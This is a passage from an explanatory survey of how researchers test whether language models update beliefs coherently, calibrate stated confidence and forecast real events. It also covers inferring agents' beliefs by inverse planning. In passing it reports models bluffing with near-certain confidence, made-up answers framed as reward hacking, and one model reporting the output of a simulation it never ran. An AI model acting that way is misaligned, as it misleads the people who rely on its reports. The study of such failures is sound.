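| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Drifts upwards | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
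| Makes half the correct change in log-odds | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Moves the wrong way | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Never changes its mind | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the second agent clearly fails. Every Bayesian agent has the martingale property, but having it does not make an agent Bayesian.

### Asking related questions separately

The simplest way to test this property is to ask a model for each probability it involves. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models in separate queries how likely an event was, how likely a second event was, and how likely the first would be with and without the second. The first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probabilities that the second event does and doesn't happen. Potash's check with hidden causes has the same form. Paleka and colleagues used ten checks in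 all, and models that did better on them overall also tended to forecast more accurately. But when they adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent, the answers improved only on the checks used for the adjustment, and the forecasts became no more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for the most profitable Dutch book against each of 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events on the next day, one per query. One model gave probabilities of 0.400 and 0.383 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.817 to the combined range instead of their sum, 0.783. Spreading a stake of 1 over three bets against these probabilities guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

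The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold across the models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, sometimes by an order of magnitude. Asking for all 14 probabilities in a single query removed almost all of the incoherence.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model they tested broke each rule of probability in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. These models can apply the rules to numbers in the same conversation, but they have no lasting record of their answers from other conversations.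 Filbry and colleagues therefore recommend that an AI scientist keep an explicit record of its beliefs across conversations.

### Letting a model invent its own evidence

The martingale property also applies to outcomes a model simulates. The learner trained on coins of every bias forecasts heads at 4/6 after three heads and a tail. If it simulates another toss, the forecast becomes 5/7 after heads and 4/7 after tails. Weighted by the forecast probabilities of heads and tails, 4/6 and 2/6, these average 4/6 again. A simulated toss contains no new information about the coin, so on average it should not change the forecast.

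Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this to test six language models of the time, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the main experiment:

1. They gave the model 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and told it that the tosses were independent.
2. They had it generate up to 200 continuations, feeding each invented toss back in as if it were real.
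3. They compared the share of heads in the first and second halves of the continuations.
4. They compared the difference with the range that an exact Bayesian predictor would produce by chance.

Most models stayed within the range with continuations of 25 tosses, although GPT-4 often did not. More drifted with 100 tosses. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, all but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented medical records that paired fever with a diagnosis. Falck and colleagues call the drift "introspective hallucination", because the model's forecast changes without any new information from outside the model.

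Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. That is fair if the claim being tested is that the models are exactly Bayesian, but long continuations are a harsh test of whether they are approximately Bayesian. A model with a 1% chance of slipping at each toss has a 22% chance of at least one slip over 25 tosses and a 63% chance over 100. Falck and colleagues expected this and put more weight on the short continuations. The two instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, may therefore damage this kind of coherence, even if training on text produces it as the meta-learning argument predicts.

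Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, and recorded the exact probability of each option before every answer. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the growing list of answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty. A list of identical answers makes the same answer more likely to come next, while a mixed list keeps the probability spread over several options.

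On a test of common sense, Llama's settled answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once in the normal way. Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to put a few "seed" answers in the prompt, each sampled from a separate, ordinary query. Five seeds reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. The second was to fine-tune the models so that the probabilities for early answers matched those for later ones. This reduced the drift further, and combining it with seeds reduced it most.

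The effect on calibration was mixed. On the same common-sense test, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 0.107 for ordinary answers. It rose to 0.197 with five seeds alone, but fell to 0.067 with seeds and fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that internal consistency does not guarantee calibration.

### Comparing each update with the evidence

None of these tests would detect the agent in the table that makes half-size updates. To detect it, researchers need to know how much the evidence should have changed the model's beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) works this out from the model's own probabilities. In one example, the model completes the sentence "My favourite author is", and the researchers record the probabilities of Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. They then insert "I prefer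 reading social observers" before the sentence and record the probabilities again. In separate runs, they measure how likely the model is to produce that remark after each author's name.

Bayes' rule in log-odds form says what the change should be:

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}}_{\text{observed update}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}}_{\text{expected update}}$$

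Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two authors and $x$ is the remark. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over many such cases. The study used 6,460 cases and tested text predictors without instruction tuning, from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91.

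A correlation doesn't show whether updates are the right size, though, because an agent that always moves half as far as it should still has a coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues also reported the slope of observed against expected updates, which should be 1. In the ten models whose slopes they list, it was between 0.30 and 0.48. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by about 1.9, so a model that starts at 50% goes to 66% instead of 80%. Larger models mostly had steeper slopes, but even the best under-reacted. Some of the under-reaction may come from noise in the measured likelihoods, which flattens the slope. Imran and colleagues could not say what caused the rest.

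The scoring method may also explain a conflict with an earlier study. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) included a check of Bayes' rule on pairs of events. According to Imran and colleagues, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on this check, although it did better on others. They suspect that the older study penalised models that make more confident predictions, because its measure was based on the size of the errors.

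The coefficient can also fall as a conversation gets longer. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied it to three models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. They measured both what the model said about the opponent and what a simple classifier could read from its internal activity. The coefficient for the internal readings was high in the first rounds but had fallen below half its starting value by round 10. Llama's updates were about the right size at first, then became too small. An agent that revises well after one observation may hardly respond to the tenth, which is a problem if the opponent changes strategy.

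### Belief entrenchment

A model can also change its mind while it reasons, without receiving anything new. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the starting belief predicts the direction of that change. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. Across many questions, He and colleagues then fitted a line:

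$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\, b_{\text{before}}$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero if the martingale property holds. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern He et al. call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, beliefs about two questions that start at 0.8 and 0.3 are 0.55 apart after one step of reasoning, up from 0.5, and the gap can keep growing with each step.

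He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast real events, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether to accept scientific papers. When a model reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject gave a positive score. The averages per step were 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for opinions and 0.09 for papers. A prompt that told the model to think critically hardly helped. The average score across all the tests was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with none and 0.082 with one that told the model to stick to its initial view. This last prompt had the highest average but also produced all three negative scores. In debates between two copies of a model about forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed clearly from zero.

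Errors in rating the starting belief are unlikely to have created this pattern. If the judge rates a starting belief too high by chance, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the score down. But the judge rates the confidence expressed in the text, and a model may state a firm view cautiously at first and plainly at the end. That would look like entrenchment even if the model's actual confidence hadn't changed. A positive score also doesn't show which belief was wrong, because becoming more confident is an improvement if the model started out too cautious.

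He and colleagues therefore compared the score with accuracy. For forecasts, combinations of model and prompt with scores further from zero had larger errors, and at a score of about 0.04 the models did worse than someone who always answers 50%. They found no such link for decisions about papers. Because the comparison is across different models and prompts, it cannot establish that entrenchment caused the errors. They also did not study how models respond to new outside evidence, or systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

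### Do better models revise better?

Imran and colleagues found that larger models update more coherently, while He and colleagues found that reasoning entrenches existing views. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient compares how a model updates on a given piece of evidence with the update its own likelihoods imply. The Martingale Score measures how a belief changes as a model reasons on its own. Imran and colleagues also tested only text predictors, while He and colleagues tested assistants.

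Each measure also misses failures that the other can detect. The agent in the table that moves the wrong way passes a martingale test but would get a negative coefficient. The agent that drifts upwards reaches odds about 2.3 times too high after either reading, but the coefficient would not show this because a constant error does not affect a correlation. The Martingale Score would also miss the drift if the agent's belief rose by the same amount from every starting belief, because the line would be flat.

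Filbry and colleagues provide the best evidence on when reasoning helps. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments. The prompt gave the prior and every probability needed to interpret the results. The model chose an experiment, saw the result and gave new probabilities, which the researchers compared with the exact posterior. Without reasoning, all five models gave badly wrong probabilities and ended up assigning the true protein far less probability than a Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent's results.

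When the posterior required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly, but with reasoning alone it made crude approximations or reported the output of a simulation it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

Reasoning helps a model calculate an update when someone supplies the likelihoods. On an open question, the model has to estimate the strength of each argument itself, and it can give more weight to arguments it already agrees with. Filbry and colleagues partly tested this with a game of 20 Questions about animals, in which the model supplied its own likelihoods. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. But it is much easier to judge whether an animal swims than whether a political argument is strong.

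A single regression could separate these failures in any task with known likelihoods:

$$\text{change in log-odds} = a + b \times \text{log-likelihood ratio} + c \times \text{prior log-odds}$$

A Bayesian agent has $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. Steady drift shows up in $a$, updates that are too small or in the wrong direction in $b$, and entrenchment in $c$. Estimating these coefficients for the same models with and without reasoning, on easy and contentious evidence, would show whether the two findings are compatible.

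### What coherence leaves open

An agent that never changes its mind satisfies the martingale property and has a Martingale Score of zero, and its beliefs at any one moment are not open to a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A tester can detect such an agent only by presenting evidence that should change its beliefs and measuring how much they change.

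More coherent models are often more accurate. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91. But general capability probably improves both, so making a particular model more coherent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues found.

All these tests also depend on how researchers measure the belief. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models' well-calibrated reports of uncertainty did not always lead to consistent actions. In the games that Sobotka and colleagues ran, classifiers reading the model's internal activity were more accurate than the model's own statements for four of the five hidden facts tested. The models often acted on neither the beliefs they stated nor those the classifiers found. In about 95% of the repeated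 games, the best response to the classifier's reading would have earned more than the model's actual play. However, a classifier can find information that the model does not use. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent, play in these games changed as expected in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

This gap is smaller in the most capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one number per case from the probability answers, treated it as the model's belief, and used it to predict the model's decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80%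 to 95% of cases in the right order. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder also let a model reason for a while, then split it into several copies and asked each one for its belief. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so the probability a model gives before reasoning may not be the one it acts on afterward.

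## Checking stated confidence against facts and forecasts

Researchers check a model's probabilities by asking it questions and comparing the probabilities with the known answers or, for questions about future events, with what later happens.

### Scoring a set of claims

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Ask many questions, and record each answer with the probability the model gives of being right.
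2. Mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Group answers with similar probabilities, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
4. In each group, find the gap between the average probability and the share of right answers.
5. Average the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Suppose a model makes 100 claims with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the gaps, 0.10.

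Saying 65% for all 200 claims would give an ECE of zero, because 130 of them were right, but it would be as uninformative as the agent that ignored its sensor. Researchers therefore add scores that judge each claim separately. For a claim with probability $p_i$ and result $y_i$, the two most common are the Brier score and the log score, which is the average of the log loss used in meta-learning:

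$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[y_i\log_2 p_i + (1-y_i)\log_2(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower is better for both. At 90%, a right claim has a Brier score of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, and the average over the 100 claims is 0.25. The claims at 60% average 0.24, so the overall score is 0.245.

| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
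|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 1.04 |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.934 |
| 90% corrected to 70%, and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.926 |

The Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating what it really believes. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Its penalty for a wrong claim made with 100% confidence is infinite, while the Brier penalty is never more than 1. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 1 bit, so the original model does better than that person on the Brier score but worse on the log score.

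Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, split the Brier score into three parts with a formula from 1973. For the original model it gives:

$$\underbrace{0.020}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{0.0025}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{0.2275}_{\text{uncertainty}} = 0.245$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability for each group of claims and how often those claims were right. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and uncertainty is the score for always stating the overall rate. Correcting 90% to 70% removes the reliability gap but can't add resolution. The model's more confident claims were right 70% of the time and its less confident ones 60%, so its confidence did little to separate right claims from wrong ones.

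### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a researcher with access to these probabilities can read off the one for the answer. This works best when the answer is a single word such as "yes", because a longer answer can be worded in many ways that split the probability between them. If the model reasons first, the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's probability is close to 1 even if the reasoning was unsound.

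Any model can be asked for its confidence as a percentage, but the percentage is generated text, and training may have done nothing to make it accurate.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement showed that the model had no reliable answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time, just as the members of an ensemble can.

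The fourth method is a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the network's answer is right. Training the probe requires access to that activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared three of these methods and a second language model trained to judge the answers. They measured the confidence of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, after training it by reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5.

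| Source of confidence | Ranking score, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Second language model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Token probabilities were far too high but ranked the answers best, so rescaling them could produce a useful measure. The probe had a low ECE and roughly captured how often the model was right, but it did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from assigning every answer a confidence of 63%, the model's overall accuracy.

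*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar contrast across four models. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. This comparison is biased towards token probabilities because the researchers had recalibrated them first. Each measure also helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other, so a developer with access to both would probably benefit from combining them.

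### Why training can damage calibration

The stated percentages in the table are worse than they look. The model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. These three figures match when a model states about 100% confidence in every answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models encourages this sort of bluffing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise its average score only when it was more than 75% sure. They want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests of honesty cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing.

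This argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain. It doesn't fully explain why the model would claim to be sure, because a model could guess and still report 30% confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only the answer, so this training doesn't push the model to keep its stated percentage accurate.

Damani and colleagues measured how training on HotpotQA changed a model's calibration. Before training, the model answered 40% of HotpotQA questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53, which suggests an average stated confidence of about 93%. Training raised accuracy to 63% and confidence to nearly 100%, so ECE fell to 0.37 only because the model was right more often. On six other datasets, which the model had not trained on, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

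*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of made-up answers, but do not separate the two experimentally. Damani and colleagues partly separate them, at least for stated confidence, by training the same model on the same questions with different rewards.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Their method subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is:

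$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is then:

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the average reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence to state is $q = p$. The average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right.

The log score would not work here, because the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average of 0.5 for correctness and lose 1 bit on the log score, for a total of −0.5. A deliberately wrong answer, stated with 0% confidence, would total 0.

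With the Brier penalty, accuracy on HotpotQA was 62%, almost the same as with the ordinary reward, and ECE fell to 0.03. On the six other datasets, ECE was 0.21, about half its value before training but seven times its value on HotpotQA. In a similar experiment in mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with the penalty, compared with 0.26 with the ordinary reward.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests, from an analysis of internal activity, that such training works because the model already has a signal of whether it is right and learns to put that signal into words better. This may also be why some of the benefit carries over to new subjects. The trained model still made mistakes, but it tended to be unsure when it was wrong.

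A developer should measure calibration on each subject where people will rely on the model. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on one set of questions is weak evidence of good calibration on another, and predictions about what a particular person believes need a separate check.

### Forecasts of real events

Models may have memorised the answers to factual questions, but they cannot have memorised the outcomes of events that happened after their training ended. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, all decided in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.120, and GPT-5.2 had the highest, 0.395.

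The second figure probably results from a misunderstanding. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once, although its answers were 65% accurate and only 40% of the events happened. It had evidently answered "no" to many questions and then stated its confidence in that answer. Where it gave more than 90%, the event happened 34% of the time, but its answer was right 72% of the time. Its average confidence was 80%, so it was still overconfident, but by about 15 percentage points rather than 40. The results for the other three models show signs of the same misunderstanding.

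Claude's forecasts were overconfident at both ends. Events it put below 10% happened 19% of the time, and events it put above 90% happened 70% of the time, though there were only 20 of the latter. Part of its overall ECE is due to chance, because with so few questions in each group, a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities would have an average ECE of about 0.06. Claude's Brier score was 0.227, compared with 0.24 for always saying 40%. Only about 0.02 of Claude's score came from miscalibration, and most of it came from not being able to tell which events would happen.

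Li and colleagues found similarly little foresight with more questions. They gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without letting them search for news. On the roughly 1,500 questions decided after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the overall frequency. Three of the four had training data that ran past June 2025 and might have contained some of the outcomes. That doesn't seem to have helped them much, since the best score came from Opus 4.1, the only one of the four whose training data ended earlier.

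### Forecasters that can search

Systems that search for news and combine several forecasts do much better. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Half its questions come from prediction platforms, and half concern data series such as share prices. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025. Superforecasters did better, with 0.081.

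By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and not in teams. Live tournaments avoid the time gap. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. On its scale, where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −20.03 in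 the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Neither 2026 result is statistically distinguishable from a tie.

ForecastBench scores on market questions partly reflect the market's accuracy, because forecasters see a recent market price for each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much seeing the price improves scores. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

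These results show that the best systems are about as accurate as expert humans, but not how well calibrated they are, because a Brier score mixes reliability with resolution. The results also mostly concern simple questions about whether something will happen. An agent choosing between actions needs conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such forecasts among the open problems.

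### Rescaling the probabilities

If a model's errors are regular, a developer can correct its probabilities afterwards without retraining it. Platt scaling fits a straight line in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ the corrected one. A slope $a$ below 1 pulls probabilities together, and a slope above 1 pushes them apart. In the worked example, $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.31$ turn 90% into 70% and leave 60% where it is. As long as $a$ is positive, the correction keeps the answers in the same order, so it improves calibration but not ranking. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls, but it overfits small samples more easily.

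Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, averaged ten forecasts per question, each based on its own news search, and found that the averages were too close to 50%. They corrected this by multiplying the log-odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, this reduced the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for superforecasters. When they instead fitted the correction on a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, which kept a little over half of the improvement.

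This seems to conflict with the overconfidence that Nel found. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models hedge, and they give examples of single forecasts that hedge. Averaging forecasts may also make the result too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, find independent evidence and each reach 70%. Their average is 70%, but combining their evidence gives 84%. Alur and colleagues also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts by pushing them away from 50%, with a best slope of 1.72. Training on ratings can't explain that result, because the superforecasters had no such training.

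A correction that suits one system can worsen another's forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of scaling to GPT-5.1 with search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A developer should fit the correction to recent forecasts from the system in use and refit it when the model, the search tool or the type of question changes.

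Rescaling can also distort comparisons when researchers apply it to only one side's forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier system that had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The researchers had applied Platt scaling to the system's forecasts but not to the crowd's. Without it, the system scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

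Yuan and colleagues got a larger improvement by reconsidering the evidence. For each question they generated related ones, such as its opposite, and had GPT-5.1 forecast them all. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the whole group. The training penalised inaccuracy (measured by the Brier score), inconsistency, and large departures from the original forecasts. The Brier score fell by 9.3%, to 0.1375, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

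Moving the original forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, and the trained model improved it by only 2.7% when it could not see the reasoning. Consistency alone therefore helped little, much as Paleka and colleagues had found. An inconsistency shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but the system has to look at the reasoning to work out which.

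## Inferring goals and beliefs from what an agent does

Researchers can check a forecast against what later happens, but nobody can look inside Anna's head to check a guess about what she believes. An observer has to work backwards from what she does. The standard method is inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make its observed actions likely. It has four steps:

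1. List the goals and beliefs the agent might have, and give each combination a prior probability.
2. For each combination, work out how likely the agent would be to take each available action.
3. Watch what the agent does.
4. Apply Bayes' rule, and use the posterior as the prior for the next action.

An observer's conclusion about what someone believes depends heavily on how reliably it thinks people act on their beliefs. Suppose Anna wants her keys, and the observer gives a probability of 0.8 to her believing they are in box A and 0.2 to her believing they are in box B. She walks to B. If people go to the box they believe in 90% of the time, the prior times the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a belief in A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a belief in B. The probability that she believes A falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.31. If people go to the box they believe in only 60% of the time, the products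 are 0.32 and 0.12, and the probability falls only to 0.73.

### The choice rule

Most work on inverse planning uses a rule in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its expected utility:

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ for an agent with belief $b$ and goal $g$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how rational the observer assumes the agent to be. The agent picks at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always picks the best action when $\beta$ is large.

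Let finding the keys be worth 1 and an empty box 0. If Anna is sure which box her keys are in, the choice depends only on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Chance she goes to the box she believes in | Probability she believes A, after walking to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.73 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.03 |

Doubt and erratic behaviour can look the same. If Anna is 70% sure of A, her expected utility is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and with $\beta$ at 2.2 she chooses A 71% of the time. Someone certain of A with $\beta$ at 0.88 would choose A just as often. To tell doubt from erratic behaviour, the observer could watch Anna choose when she has nothing to doubt, for example when both boxes are open.

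Anna's goal may be uncertain too. Suppose her umbrella is in box B, she knows it, and there is a 10% chance that she wants the umbrella instead of the keys. With the 90% rule, her walk to B gives:

| Goal | Where she believes the keys are | Prior | Chance of walking to B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | A | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Keys | B | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Umbrella | A | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
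| Umbrella | B | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

The probability that she believes the keys are in A is now 0.44 instead of 0.31, because she might be walking to get the umbrella. If she then takes the umbrella and leaves, the walk is no longer evidence about where she believes the keys are, and the probability returns to 0.8. An observer that had not considered the umbrella would have stayed at 0.31.

### Bayesian theory of mind

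In papers from 2009, 2011 and 2017, Chris Baker and colleagues developed this method into a theory of how people understand each other. In their Bayesian theory of mind, an observer models an agent as perceiving the world, updating its beliefs and acting more or less rationally. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to this model to infer what the agent wants, believes and has seen. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind*, this is still the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about other minds.

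*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to sentences about beliefs, such as "the player thinks the key might be in box 2". In its system, LaBToM, a small language model translates each sentence into a formula about the probability the player assigns to something. "Believes" means a probability of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.20 and "must" at least 0.95. The system then uses inverse planning to work out how well the formula fits what the player has done.

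The experiment used 20 animated mazes. In each, a player was trying to reach one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and the keys were hidden in boxes. One group of people wrote sentences about what the player believed. About 200 others watched the animations and rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true, either of the player's current beliefs or of the beliefs it started with. The table gives the correlation of each system's ratings with the average human ratings:

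| System | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM with a player that heads for the gem and never plans to fetch a key | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM with a player that knows where every key is | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The two restricted versions of the system, which leave out false beliefs or planning, cannot explain why a player would walk to an empty box.

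In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, and both LaBToM and people rate "the player believes that box 3 is empty" as more likely true than false. The player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3. Both now rate that sentence as probably false. They also lower their rating of "the player initially believed that box 3 was empty", but by less. The player may have started out sure that box 3 was empty, or may only have thought box 2 was the better one to try first. LaBToM can represent this difference because it keeps its own uncertainty about the player separate from the player's uncertainty about the boxes. GPT-4o often gave ratings of 0.8 or more to sentences that people found unlikely, which suggests that it gave too little weight to evidence against them.

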